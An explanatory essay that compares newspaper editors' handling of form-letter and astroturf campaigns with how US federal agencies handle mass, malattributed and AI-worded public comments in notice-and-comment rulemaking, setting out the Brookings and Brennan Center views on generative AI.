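# Form letters to newspapers as a precedent for AI-written comments in rulemaking

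## How letters pages and rulemaking dockets handle mail

A form letter is written by an organiser and sent by many people under their own names, with little or no change. US newspapers and federal agencies receive a great many of them. Newspapers get them as letters to the editor, and an editor picks some of the letters to print. Agencies get them as comments in notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone and must consider them before it issues the final rule. The agency keeps the comments in a docket, the public file of that rulemaking.

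Editors learned to spot and discount form letters largely because the copies matched. Language models weaken that clue because an organiser can now use them to word every supporter's letter differently. The editors' experience is a guide to how such campaigns will affect rulemaking only to the extent that an agency's job resembles an editor's, and the two jobs differ in several respects.

### From the mailbag to the printed page

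Letters editors choose which letters to print. The New York Times, in *Submit a Letter to The Editor*, asks for 150 to 200 words, generally about an article from the past seven days, with the writer's town and phone number. The letter must be exclusive to the paper, which does not publish open letters or letters from third parties. Writers generally hear within a week if their letter is selected, and otherwise may hear nothing. The Florida Times-Union told readers that it could not acknowledge all mail or give reasons for leaving a letter out, in a policy reprinted in CSAC's *Selected Newspaper's Policies Regarding Letters to the Editor*, a University of Wisconsin collection.

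According to Craig Silverman's *Letter Imperfect* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2009), staff usually edit a letter that passes the initial selection, look for glaring factual errors and send the edited version to the writer for approval. Most publications also telephone the writer. In 2004 Thomas Feyer, then letters editor of the Times, listed the questions he asked on that call: did you write the letter, is it exclusive to us, and do you have a connection to the subject? In December 2008 the paper skipped the check. Staff emailed an edited letter to someone using the name of Bertrand Delanoë, the mayor of Paris, got no reply, and posted it anyway. The letter was a hoax, and the Times apologised. Phone calls are a practical safeguard for a newspaper because staff need to check only the few letters they mean to print.

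Practice varies with the size of the paper. The Portland Press Herald in Maine receives more letters than it can print, requires a real first and last name, and refuses letters "authored" by organisations or committees. The Harvard Press, a small-town Massachusetts paper, is more open, and *We get letters* says it is inclined to accept most letters that are civil, of local interest and, as near as the staff can determine, true. The paper has a legal reason to care whether letters are true, because a newspaper is responsible for the letters it prints in a way that a social media site is not. At TBR News Media, staff who cannot confirm a stated fact ask the writer for a source, according to its editorial *Substance over slander*.

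The number of letters a newspaper receives on each side of an issue can affect how many it prints from each. Patricia Graham, an editor writing for the Canadian journalism site J-Source, explained that when letters on a subject exceed the space, editors either print the two sides in roughly equal numbers or keep the ratio in which the letters arrived. She prefers to keep the ratio. An organiser who floods an editor like her with letters can therefore change the balance of views on the page, unless the editor recognises the campaign first.

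### From the proposed rule to the final one

Rulemaking is slower and far more formal. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set out its basic steps, which are now in section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. An agency can make rules only where a statute authorizes it to. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the agency's draft proposal if the rule is "significant", meaning that it has large economic effects or raises important policy issues.

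The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must identify the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or a description of the issues. Since 2023, it has also had to link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.

The comment period comes next, and the statute sets no length for it. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) cites a presidential order that recommends at least 60 days, while the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) gives a general range of 30 to 60 days, and 180 or more for some complex rules. Most agencies solicit comments mainly through the website Regulations.gov, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. Commenters type into a box or attach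 a file. EPPC's *Public Comments on Agency Rulemaking*, a how-to sheet from a Washington think tank, lists anonymous filing as one of the options on the form, whereas the Press Herald would reject an anonymous letter without reading it.

When the comment period closes, agency staff sort and analyse the comments, and some use software that groups identical or nearly identical texts. They typically answer comments by concern rather than one by one, and most of the answers appear in the final rule (Office of the Federal Register, 2014). If the comments persuade the agency to change course, it can make minor changes and go ahead, publish a supplemental proposal and invite comments again, or drop the rule. If it goes ahead, it publishes the final text with a preamble that sets out the rule's basis and purpose and responds to the major criticisms. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days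 later, and opponents can challenge it in court.

A comment campaign matters only where an agency opens a docket, and some rules can skip the comment stage. An agency may skip it for "good cause", such as the natural disasters and public health emergencies cited as examples by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The statute also exempts rules about grants, benefits, loans, contracts and public property. The Department of Health and Human Services generally took comments on such rules anyway until March 2025, when it dropped that policy and left the choice to its component agencies (GAO, 2025).

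### What the law requires of an agency

The statute entitles "interested persons" to submit "written data, views, or arguments". In practice, anyone can comment on any part of a proposal. The agency must consider the relevant material in the comments, but it need not reply to every remark. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Lawyers and officials often call a comment "substantive" if it contains facts or arguments that bear on the rule, and the agency may have to answer such comments. A bare statement of support or opposition is not substantive, however many people send it.

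Courts enforce the duty to respond to comments by reviewing the agency's reasons. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement of a rule against the states and industry groups that had asked for relief. The Court found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to explain the rule reasonably, because it had left a concern raised in comments unanswered. EPA had proposed a single air-pollution plan for 23 states and had determined which controls were cost-effective by assuming that all of them would take part. Commenters, including a cement trade association, warned that EPA would need a new assessment if some states fell out of the plan. Twelve eventually did, and they accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions that EPA had planned to address. EPA had responded to the warning only with a clause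 that kept the plan in force for the remaining states.

EPA argued that nobody had raised this objection during the comment period. The majority answered that a party need not have made the identical argument, as long as the agency had notice of the concern. The ruling was preliminary and arose under the Clean Air Act, but its test, whether a rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious", also applies to agency rules generally. Officials with a very full docket can therefore lose a rule over a point raised in a few comments, even if the commenters put it imperfectly.

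The number of comments on each side has no comparable legal force. The Office of the Federal Register tells the public that rulemaking is "not like a ballot initiative" and that an agency may not base a final rule on the number of comments for or against it. A Federalist Society panel announcement described a "major disconnect" between the public, which tends to see commenting as a vote, and regulators, who value comments only for technical information.

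The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements in how other agencies work, took no side in the dispute. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) gives advice on processing comments and expressly leaves open what weight, if any, the number of comments deserves. Randolph May, a senior fellow of the conference, supported it on that condition and warned against treating rulemaking as a plebiscite. A huge response may still sway officials in practice.

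### Where an editor and an agency part ways

The most important difference is that an editor is freer than an agency to ignore mail. An editor can discard a letter merely on the suspicion that it belongs to a campaign, and a mistake disappoints one reader. An agency must accept every comment that arrives by the deadline and review it for points that need an answer. It may post one copy of a campaign letter to represent thousands, but it cannot ignore the letter's argument.

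Some rulemaking dockets also receive far more mail than a letters page. A heated local issue might bring an editor dozens of letters, and most dockets are no busier than that. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report by academic consultants, gives a few dozen comments as its example of a normal response. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov and 19.77 million published comments, an average of about 317 per docket. Hardly any dockets are close to that average, because a small number of mobilised responses dominate the total. Published comments rose from an average of about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, though the early records are patchy, to 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, an increase that the number of dockets does not explain.

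Dockets with 100,000 or more comments are still rare. One of them, EPA's proposal on which waters federal law protects, closed in October 2026 with 121,798 comments, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Federal Communications Commission, which runs its own filing system, received almost 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. No agency could telephone that many people, a task no letters editor has ever faced.

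People also write to newspapers and agencies for different reasons. Those who write letters to the editor want to reach readers. The ACLU of Washington recommends such letters to its supporters because they reach a large audience, elected officials often monitor them, and they create an "impression of widespread support". The Union of Concerned Scientists says even unpublished letters help, since editors notice how many they receive on a topic. People who submit comments want to change a rule, and only an agency official has to read what they write.

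Large campaigns blur this last distinction, because the size of a docket is news. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a 2026 proposal about federal grants as a measure of public interest. Marcum and Haddad put the true figure at a little over 164,000. Until September 2026, the comment form let anyone who attached a file claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to the displayed total. In a test on another docket, they raised the count from 310 to over a million by the next day. An organiser who wants a headline can use a docket much as earlier organisers used the letters page, even if the comments contain nothing that the agency must answer.

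### Who signed, and who chose the words

A mass comment campaign is an organised effort that produces many comments on one proposal. The consultants' report for ACUS used a narrower definition that required the comments to be identical or nearly identical. That made sense in 2021, but it now leaves out campaigns that use a language model to vary the text. A campaign may be open about who organised it, but it is astroturf if the organiser presents it as spontaneous public opinion.

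Balla and colleagues separate three worries about such campaigns: duplicate texts, false names and automation. Most cases can be sorted by whether the signer is a real person who consented and whether the wording is copied or varied.

| | Copied wording | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Real signer who consents** | Form letter | AI-varied letter |
| **False name, or a real name without consent** | Copied malattributed comment | Machine-worded comment under a false name |

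A malattributed comment is one that somebody files under the name of a person who did not write or approve it, or who does not exist. An AI-varied letter is a campaign letter that software words differently for each signer. Suppose an agency proposes a rule on draining wetlands:

- Form letter: a birdwatching club writes three paragraphs against the rule, and 4,000 members send them unchanged under their own names.
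- AI-varied letter: the club has a language model write a different letter for each of the 4,000 members, who read their letters and send them.
- Copied malattributed comment: a developer's consultant files one paragraph in favour of the rule 4,000 times, under names from a mailing list whose owners know nothing about it.
- Machine-worded comment under a false name: the consultant has a language model write 4,000 different comments and files each under a name from the same list.

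Anyone who compares the texts can find the copied letters, including near-duplicates, which share most of their wording. The AI-varied letters are harder to identify. Like them, a letter that one citizen wrote alone has a real signer and its own wording, so the two kinds may look alike. An AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, might separate them. It could not separate the birdwatchers' letters from those of the consultant's invented supporters, because a model wrote both sets, so somebody would have to ask the signers.

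It is not always clear whether someone consented to a comment. The net neutrality docket included comments from people who "unwittingly gave permission" for the filing, a phrase that Balla and colleagues quote. If these people never approved the text, the comments are malattributed, even if they ticked a box giving permission. The law on machine-written text is also unsettled. ACUS observed that computer-generated comments may raise legal issues because the statute refers to "interested persons". That doubt seems weaker for the birdwatchers, because each of them read a letter and chose to send it.

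A comment's place in the grid does not determine whether it is substantive. For example, the consultant's fake comments could include an accurate drainage figure that the agency had missed. A newspaper editor who discovered a false name on a letter would discard it. If an agency relies on a comment that it knows was submitted under a false name, ACUS advises it to place an anonymised version in the docket and disclose the reliance when it publishes the final rule.

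## How newspaper editors dealt with form letters

Newspaper editors complained about form letters long before email. James Casto, in *GOP's Got Green Thumb for Astroturf* (2003), wrote that email had made them easier to send and harder to spot, since one email looks much like another. An editorial writer in Fort Worth told him that she first noticed the trend in letters from animal rights groups. Other editors then reported batches of identical letters about abortion. Editors whom The Christian Science Monitor interviewed in August 2005 for *In letters to the editor, too many copycats* said that form letters first began arriving in large numbers in about 2000.

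### The main campaigns, 2003 to 2018

The best-known case began on a website run by the Republican National Committee (RNC). Supporters picked a letter from a menu and clicked on the name of a newspaper, and the site sent the letter. Each letter earned five points, plus two if the paper printed it. Supporters could exchange 95 points for a mouse pad, so 19 letters were enough even if none were printed. An Ohio man told Casto that he had sent 40 to 50.

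In January 2003 bloggers noticed that letters opening "When it comes to the economy, President Bush is demonstrating genuine leadership" kept appearing under different names. Declan McCullagh, a technology reporter, told the radio programme On the Media that he had found about a dozen. The Christian Science Monitor's *Faking the voice of the people* reported that one blog had counted nearly 75 papers. It also mentioned earlier letters in Wisconsin that came from a Planned Parenthood website. That February, Glenn Weiser reported in the weekly Metroland that The Boston Globe had discovered it had printed four of the Republican National Committee's letters since mid-October, and that it then received more than 40 others.

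President Bush's re-election campaign offered a more flexible tool, which Toff described in the Harvard Crimson in February 2004. Supporters clicked a green check mark to keep a ready-made paragraph or a red X to delete it, then chose from a list of local newspapers. The Washington Post found identical phrasing in about 20 dailies that August. Sheldon Rampton of PR Watch, a site that tracks public relations campaigns, put the figure at 60 or more, relying on the liberal blog Daily Kos.

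Roth (2004), in *Not All Letters are Created Equal*, objected to the Post's description of John Kerry's campaign as doing much the same. Kerry's website gave volunteers tips and talking points, but no letters to paste. One of its weekly assignments, which the blogger jbliii (2004) reposted in *Latest Media Corps assignment*, told supporters to write to local papers about Bush's "record of repeated failures" and supplied "writing points" on education, health care and other issues. Both campaigns were organising letters, but when a supporter put Kerry's points into his own words, an editor had no copied sentence to find.

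John Roberts's nomination to the Supreme Court in 2005 brought letters from both sides. Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian group, had a "letter writing wizard" that let supporters assemble a letter from sample paragraphs. Its previous campaign, against the Senate filibuster, got at least 31 letters published in daily papers, including two in the St. Louis Post-Dispatch. MoveOn, a liberal group, told the Monitor that people had sent nearly 60,000 letters through its site defending the filibuster, and more than 35,000 calling for the dismissal of Karl Rove, a White House adviser.

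Companies also used the letters page. In 2009 Massachusetts newspapers received letters from older people who wanted Congress to protect Medicare Advantage, the government-subsidised private health plans. Columbia Journalism Review's *A Laurel to the Eagle-Tribune* (2009) recounted how the Eagle-Tribune in North Andover traced the letters to Dewey Square, a consulting firm, and to a coalition that the health insurers' trade group had created. The coalition offered free food and door prizes to draw people to meetings.

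Michael Saltsman of the Employment Policies Institute was the only signer of a letter campaign against higher minimum wages. The institute's website linked to nearly 90 of his letters in small papers. John Stoehr, a Connecticut editor who received one, found that many were duplicates with small changes to suit the article they answered. Stoehr reported in *Letters Man* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2011) that Saltsman's employer ran a lobbying firm with fast-food clients.

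In July 2018 at least 21 newspapers, including the Dallas Morning News and the Washington Times, printed a letter against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court that was identical down to the punctuation. The copies appeared over four days, each under a different name. The Dallas paper deleted its copy and published a correction. This account comes from Hot Air, a conservative blog, which cited the Daily Mail. Three liberal groups denied responsibility, and the organiser remained unknown.

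### Names, addresses and telephone calls

Editors' first safeguard was to ask for a full name, a home address and a daytime telephone number. According to the policies that CSAC collected, the Herald-Palladium in Michigan tried to verify by post any letter that it could not verify by telephone, and printed no unverified letters. Such details expose an invented writer only if somebody checks them. Dan Radmacher, an editorial writer in Roanoke, Virginia, drove to the address on one suspicious letter and found that it did not exist. In 2005 the Tracy Press in California printed a letter signed "Jimmy Briggs" that attacked the local high school's football coaches. Briggs probably had not written it, and Matthews (2005) admitted in *No room for bogus letter-writers* that the paper had made no more than a cursory check.

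Telephoning the signer works better, because the signer may know nothing about the letter. That happened at the Eagle-Tribune during the Medicare campaign. Gloria Gosselin, 75, told the paper that she had not written the letter that bore her name. Another woman, whose letter said her Medicare Advantage plan was important to her, did not know what such a plan was. A man who said he was Gosselin's grandson had also called the editor, Ken Johnson, to ask whether her letter had run. He turned out to be an intern at Dewey Square. The firm's spokeswomen replied that the signers might have forgotten the letters, and that people can like their health plan without knowing what type it is. Johnson searched online and found that many other small papers had printed letters from the campaign.

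Telephoning writers to verify their letters failed to stop Kyle Vallone, a Republican activist in California, who set up free voicemail boxes for his invented writers and put on accents to match their names. Webster reported in *How the 'Contra Costa Times' Uncovered a Letters-to-the-Editor Scam* that Vallone admitted to working on as many as 200 false letters to at least three newspapers. Two of those papers routinely telephoned writers, and both had already caught him in other deceptions without realising he was also writing under more names.

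A reporter at the Contra Costa Times exposed him in 2005, after months of work, by searching piles of letters for recurring telephone numbers. That year the North Coast Journal, also in California, compared the internet addresses hidden in its email and found that letters from "R. Trent Williams" came from the same connection as those of Richard Salzman, a local political figure. The paper had been printing letters from "Williams" for months and checked only after a reader complained. A rival paper took the matter to the police, who seized Salzman's computer, according to Capitol Weekly. California law makes it a misdemeanour to sign another person's name to a letter to a newspaper.

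Verifying the sender does not catch an ordinary form letter, because its signer is real and willing. A small paper in central Indiana, for example, called or emailed the sender of every letter before publication. One of its editors told This Modern World, a cartoonist's blog, in early 2003 that staff asked, "is this your letter and is it OK to print?" and relied on the answer. The paper still ran at least one of the RNC's letters. The editor blamed the signers, who he thought were willing to lie, and an editorial in Maine's Sun Journal made the same charge. Some of them surely did lie, but a supporter who had chosen a letter, agreed with it and put her name to it could have said yes in good faith.

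### The organisers' reply

Organisers defended themselves with a similar point. Gary Schneeberger, a former newspaper editor who helped write the sample paragraphs for Focus on the Family, said the group was lending its supporters a "professional communicator" to frame their ideas. He noted that editors rewrite much of what appears under reporters' names, and that newspapers quote a president's speeches as if he had written them. Ben Brandzel of MoveOn agreed that copying was fine: "What matters is whether or not you believe in what you are saying." Michael McCurry, once President Clinton's press secretary and by then head of a company that ran online campaigns, told critics to "grow up and join the Internet Age", according to PR Watch's *"Canned PR Material" Not Welcome*.

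Brandzel did object to using people's names without their consent. In 2003 an army battalion commander in Iraq wrote a first-person letter about his pride in serving there, and newspapers received copies under the names of soldiers in the regiment. Brandzel said some soldiers had never signed the letter and did not know that anyone was using their names.

A copied letter can state a sincere opinion, as the organisers said, but editors objected mainly to what publishing it led readers to believe. Renee Loth, who ran the Globe's editorial page, said readers could assume that a letter was not "canned public relations material". Frank Partsch, editorial page editor in Omaha, wanted spontaneous discussion by readers and refused to run his page as a bulletin board for political movements. On that view, a form letter misleads readers even if every signer means it, because it looks like one neighbour's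 unprompted response to the news.

Academic work on letters pages gives the organisers some support. Karin Wahl-Jorgensen, a journalism scholar whose argument Andrew Wood of San José State University summarised in course notes, distinguished letters by individuals from letters by activists. She linked the activists to "counter-publics", organised groups that resist the dominant discourse. If the public consists of several such groups, an editor who prints only unprompted letters from individuals leaves out part of the public.

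### Original wording

Most newspapers already required original letters. In February 2003 the Globe also began confirming that signers had written any letter that could be part of an organised campaign. This addressed a gap in the Indiana paper's question, since a signer willing to call a letter hers might hesitate to say she had written it. Signers willing to lie could still get through, and the Globe asked only when it suspected a campaign.

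Editors also had to decide how much borrowed text to allow in a letter. The Herald in Everett, Washington, counted letters assembled from paragraphs in a website's letter-writing wizard as form letters, even if no two matched word for word, because the site had supplied the language and the talking points. The Herald's *Turf toe* (2005) suggested readers ask themselves whether they would write the letter on paper, entirely in their own words. Naral Pro-Choice America, which opposed John Roberts's nomination to the Supreme Court, gave its supporters a sample letter but told them to add their own thoughts.

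The Indiana editor applied a looser standard. At a peace rally, an elderly man asked him to run an anti-war letter that had first appeared in a Tennessee paper. The editor said his paper would be reluctant to run it, but would probably be happy to if the man retyped it, reworded it slightly and signed it, because the paper would then have no way of knowing that it had run elsewhere. Under this standard, people could submit someone else's argument in slightly different words, so it kept out form letters only because most senders did not bother to reword them.

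### Searches, telltale phrases and the alert list

Editors could find form letters by searching for the copied wording. Jarrett House North's *A postscript to astroturf* (2003) recommended regular online searches for key phrases in any suspect letter, which is how bloggers had found the RNC's. By 2004, Joe Corrado, editor in chief of a group of papers near Chicago, had made it standard practice to check the Bush site and other political sites, and he estimated that he had held back dozens of letters. He was writing to Rick Klau, a reader who had caught two that slipped through. Klau's *Joe Corrado, Editor in Chief of Sun Publications, responds re astroturf* (2004) proposed a shared collection of campaign texts against which any newspaper could check its mail automatically. One of Klau's readers pointed out that senders might add a few words of their own, so searching for one or two main sentences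 would work better than searching for the whole letter.

Editors could spot some form letters without a search. Rosenberg (2003) recalled in *How green was my astroturf* that the online magazine Salon received dozens of emails with the same first sentence and the recipient's address at the top, as in a paper letter, and that they went straight into the trash. The Daily Pilot in southern California learned to recognise letters from supporters of a proposed boardwalk by the opening "I'm told that you are conducting a poll about". The Herald grew suspicious when many readers wrote about an asbestos bill that it had never covered. Style was a less dependable clue. Johnson thought the Medicare letters read like the work of a corporate marketing department, whereas the Indiana editor thought the RNC's letters had worked because they were simple and almost homey.

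Editors also warned one another. The National Conference of Editorial Writers ran an email list with some 600 subscribers, and suspicious letters were its most consistent topic in 2004, according to a report in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher that Rampton quoted. A warning could spare hundreds of papers from having to discover the same campaign themselves. But someone had to spot the campaign first, and the warning helped only editors who subscribed and read it in time.

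Both methods missed letters that they should have caught. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution printed the RNC's letter again about two weeks after bloggers had exposed it. The Detroit News ran two nearly identical letters a week apart, which a search of its own archive would have revealed. *Impersonal Correspondence* (2006), in the public relations trade publication Holmes Report, carried a prediction that the practice would soon die out because a Google search could expose it so easily. Twelve years later, the Kavanaugh letter got into 21 papers. The first paper to print it would have found no earlier copy online, but some of the later ones probably could have. Stoehr attributed such lapses to letters editors always being in a hurry and to letters being last, or nearly last, among their daily concerns.

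### Limits on how much to print

Editors also limited the space a campaign could win, for example by restricting how often one person could appear. In undated advice to editors, NENPA, a New England newspaper association, suggested allowing each person one letter for a primary election and one for the general election. It also told editors to watch for several letters from the same email address or fax number. Some papers charged for election letters, which NENPA's adviser thought would stifle debate.

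A limit on letters per writer stops a local enthusiast from filling the page. It did not stop Saltsman, who needed only one letter in each of many papers, or the RNC's supporters, who were all different people. Vallone evaded it by using dozens of pseudonyms.

When a batch of form letters arrived, the Indiana paper usually printed the first and ignored the rest. Another option was to print one letter with a list of everyone who had sent it. Readers then saw the signers' opinion once, and an organiser gained little from the extra copies. The Herald was stricter and, by late August 2005, had published none of the dozens of letters it received about Roberts. This kept out the campaigns, but it also seems to have excluded at least one real reader, since the editorial quoted a letter about the nomination that the paper considered authentic.

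Stoehr printed Saltsman's letter and their argument over it under a headline that called Saltsman a flack. Other editors ran the letter unchanged. One editor in Wisconsin told Stoehr that a suspected agenda did not disqualify a letter, because the paper wanted its letters to take strong positions.

Editors who balanced the page by viewpoint had some protection even against campaigns they never noticed. Columbia Journalism Review sampled letters pages in March and April 2003 and found that opponents of the Iraq war dominated the mail, as its article *When an Editor Chases "Balance" Over a Cliff* (2004) recounted. Three of the ten papers studied still printed equal numbers for and against. The Register-Guard in Eugene, Oregon, received seven antiwar letters for every pro-war one but printed equal numbers of each. Under this policy, sending more letters for one side does not win it more space.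 However, the page no longer reflects what readers sent, whether or not anyone organised them.

In an experiment during the 2008 presidential election, Butler and Schofield (*Were newspapers more interested in pro-Obama letters to the editor in 2008*, 2010) sent letters supporting Barack Obama or John McCain to 100 major newspapers. The papers showed more interest in the McCain letters, and were most likely to be interested in a letter supporting the candidate they had not endorsed. An organiser would therefore have gained more by choosing papers carefully than by sending more copies.

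### The letters that nobody caught

Almost every figure in this record is a count of letters that somebody recognised as form letters. Corrado did not know exactly how many he had held back, and could not have known how many he had printed without noticing. The Herald was judging by the form letters it had identified when it wrote that they were usually easy to tell from real ones. Readers caught some that editors missed. In *Wizards infiltrate letters to editor*, Barkulis told the Daily Herald in Illinois that she subscribed to the mailing lists of both MoveOn and the Republicans, and had seen MoveOn's sample letters in the paper many times.

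The organisers' own figures suggest that editors may have missed many form letters. Brandzel estimated that newspapers had published one in five of MoveOn's letters, which would mean close to 12,000 from the filibuster campaign alone. The Monitor reported that at least 45 published letters from a different campaign, about withdrawal from Iraq, repeated MoveOn's talking points word for word. Brandzel had a reason to exaggerate, and nobody appears to have checked his estimate. But a search for copied phrases would miss any letter in which a supporter had reworded the points. MoveOn's website also stopped identical letters from reaching the same newspaper, which deprived editors of the easiest way to spot a form letter.

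The count is uncertain even for Vallone, whom a reporter investigated for months. According to Writers Write's *Who Writes Those Letters to the Editor* (2005), the Contra Costa Times established that he had submitted more than 100 letters under false identities, and the figure of 200 was his own estimate. Researchers could get a better measure by sending campaign letters themselves and recording how many were printed. Butler and Schofield used a similar design, but they tested which candidate editors preferred, not whether editors could spot a campaign.

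Copied wording was already becoming a less reliable sign of a form letter in 2003. McCullagh told On the Media that he had talked to a programmer whose software built customised letters for a political party, which he did not name. A member could ask for an angry, sarcastic, polite or lighthearted tone, and the program chose and arranged paragraphs from a large stock. McCullagh expected such letters to become harder to recognise. He thought editors might eventually have to phone the signers and ask what they meant by the wording of the second paragraph.

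## Three views of what the form-letter record predicts

In 2003 McCullagh expected letters written by software to get past editors who looked for copied phrases. Writers on rulemaking disagree about how much comments written this way will matter in a docket. Some think agencies will cope, because the law never required them to count letters. Others think agencies, like editors, caught campaigns by their repeated wording and will now miss them. Still others see nothing wrong with borrowed wording as long as the signer is real.

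Most of these writers, though not the security technologist Bruce Schneier, discuss comments or mail to elected officials without mentioning newspapers. For those who don't mention them, the link to the letters page is inferred from what they say about dockets.

### The precedent holds

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* grew out of a study that academic consultants did for ACUS. The consultants wrote that such comments "do not represent a crisis for the regulatory state at this time". They knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules or to rulemaking as a whole. They published the paper in April 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2020 they had interviewed staff at four rulemaking agencies and the office that runs Regulations.gov, and they did not claim that the sample was representative.

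Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* carried the argument into the ChatGPT period in early 2023. One of its authors had worked on the ACUS study. Richard Pierce, a senior fellow of the conference, had made a blunter version of the same argument in a statement attached to the ACUS recommendation. Put together, their case runs as follows:

1. The laws that govern regulatory decisions "generally do not call upon, or allow" agencies to factor in public opinion. Agencies want substantive and technical information from comments.
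2. The number of comments would be a poor measure of opinion anyway, because the people who comment are not a representative sample of the population.
3. Agencies already work on this basis. They use software to group similar comments, and their staff try to substantiate what a comment asserts before relying on it. A false name is therefore less likely to mislead them than one might expect.
4. Generative AI makes mass comments cheaper and more varied, but a bare preference is still not evidence.
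5. Therefore AI-worded campaigns will cost agencies time, as form letters did, and will seldom mislead them.

On this view, an agency is like the Indiana editor who printed the first copy of a form letter and ignored the rest. The agency answers each argument once, so an organiser gains nothing by sending the same argument again in different words.

Pierce wrote that comments merely stating support or opposition "have no value in an agency's decision-making process", but he still thought mass campaigns were harmful. He predicted that companies with money at stake would imitate the net neutrality campaigns and bury the useful comments in noise. Randolph May, who had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding for 15 years, said this had already happened. In his experience, the flood of comments in 2017 often overwhelmed the Federal Communications Commission's filing system and made it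 nearly impossible to search for comments with relevant data. Both men wanted ACUS to consider how to discourage such campaigns.

The sponsors' spending is hard to explain on this view. Internet providers paid consultants $8.2 million to generate comments against net neutrality, according to Pierce, and they wasted that money if the number of comments doesn't matter. May thought it was "blinking reality" to deny that both sides expected the comment count to affect the outcome. Both sides may have been wrong about that, or they may have wanted the numbers for another audience, such as Congress or the press.

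The Brookings essay also qualifies its own reassurance. It predicts that varied comments will strain the software that groups similar texts, which would slow down rulemaking and might suit a group that wants to "gum up the works". It presents comments that seem to offer evidence as a greater concern. The ACUS study could play down false names partly because fake comments contained so little that an agency would use. A language model can supply plausible studies and figures, which are what agency staff look for.

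The essay's worst case is a "pooling equilibrium", a game theory term for a situation in which honest and dishonest senders give the same signal, so the receiver cannot tell them apart and treats them all alike. Officials might then assume that any comment could be fake and discount every one. The essay responds that the Administrative Procedure Act does not let agencies dismiss all comments in this way, and that courts can review a rule based on invented facts. This response is only partly convincing, because courts cannot easily make officials take a comment seriously, even when they can make the agency respond to it.

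The authors are also uneasy about calling this an arms race. Commenters adopt better tools and agencies buy better tools to handle the results, but the money is wasted if the docket doesn't represent the public or inform the agency. They also find the phrase "troubling" for a process that is supposed to welcome public input. Even a good AI-text detector might be of little use to an agency, because the statute requires only that the commenter be a person, and a person can submit a comment no matter who or what drafted it. By contrast, the Herald could refuse a letter in 2005 simply because a website had supplied the words.

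### The precedent breaks

The Brennan Center (2023), a law and policy institute at New York University, published the fullest statement of the opposing view, in an essay by Douglas Kriner, Mekela Panditharatne and Daniel Weiner. Their argument has these steps:

1. Regulators uncovered the fake comments in the 2017 net neutrality docket "only because hundreds of thousands of the comments were uncannily similar".
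2. Generative AI can write millions of unique and varied comments in favour of one position.
3. Software that tries to recognise machine-written text is not accurate enough to replace the lost clue. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, and the law on public comments probably rules out any tool that is not highly accurate.
4. Officials cannot respond to the public unless they can tell what it wants, and the comment process is one of the main ways in which agencies find out.
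5. Therefore agencies will find it much harder to tell which comments reflect real opinion, and fraudsters may dupe them or divert their attention.

The essay compares AI-written comments with the form letters that astroturf campaigns sent to elected officials. It does not discuss newspapers, but the first step of its argument also fits what happened on their letters pages, where a repeated sentence exposed the Republican National Committee's campaign.

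The essay conflicts most directly with Brookings at the fourth step. If the law does not let an agency decide by public opinion, misjudging that opinion matters little. If officials do use comments to gauge what people want, as the Brennan Center essay assumes, the same mistake could change a rule. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what comments are for, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about what AI can do.

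The first step is too strong. Copied wording was an important clue in 2017, but Balla and colleagues list several others. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. About a third of the comments came from temporary or disposable email domains, and one submitter was responsible for more than seven million. None of these clues depends on the comments' wording. Vallone's recurring telephone numbers and the internet address behind the "R. Trent Williams" letters also helped editors. Using a language model does not remove such traces, although a more careful organiser might.

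Schneier predicted in *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse* (Schneier on Security, January 2020) that AI-driven personas would soon write personalised letters to newspapers and individual comments to agencies. He pointed out that 1.3 million of the net neutrality comments came from one template, with some words altered to make each look unique. The organisers had tried to vary the wording, much as the political party's program did in 2003, but they did it badly. Schneier also cited Max Weiss, a Harvard student who submitted 1,000 machine-written comments on a Medicaid proposal. Officials accepted them as real until Weiss told them otherwise.

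Schneier saw no good technical remedy for fake personas. He expected their disguises to stay ahead of detection, and he knew of no system for verifying identity that would protect privacy and work for billions of users. He wrote that fake personas might drown out a debate without tilting it either way.

The Brennan Center's best evidence comes from mail to politicians. In 2020 researchers sent about 35,000 emails on policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. People wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model of the time, wrote the rest. On three issues the legislators replied to both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates. On three others they replied less often to the machine-written emails, but only by 2 percent on average. Models have improved since, so the gap has probably not widened. However, an agency can compare each comment with the rest of the docket,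 while a legislator reading one email has nothing to compare it with.

Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Los Angeles Times that AI is "absolutely the next step in digital astroturfing". Government Technology carried the report as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Woolley worried that campaigns can make people appear to want things they do not, and that public bodies have no systems for dealing with this.

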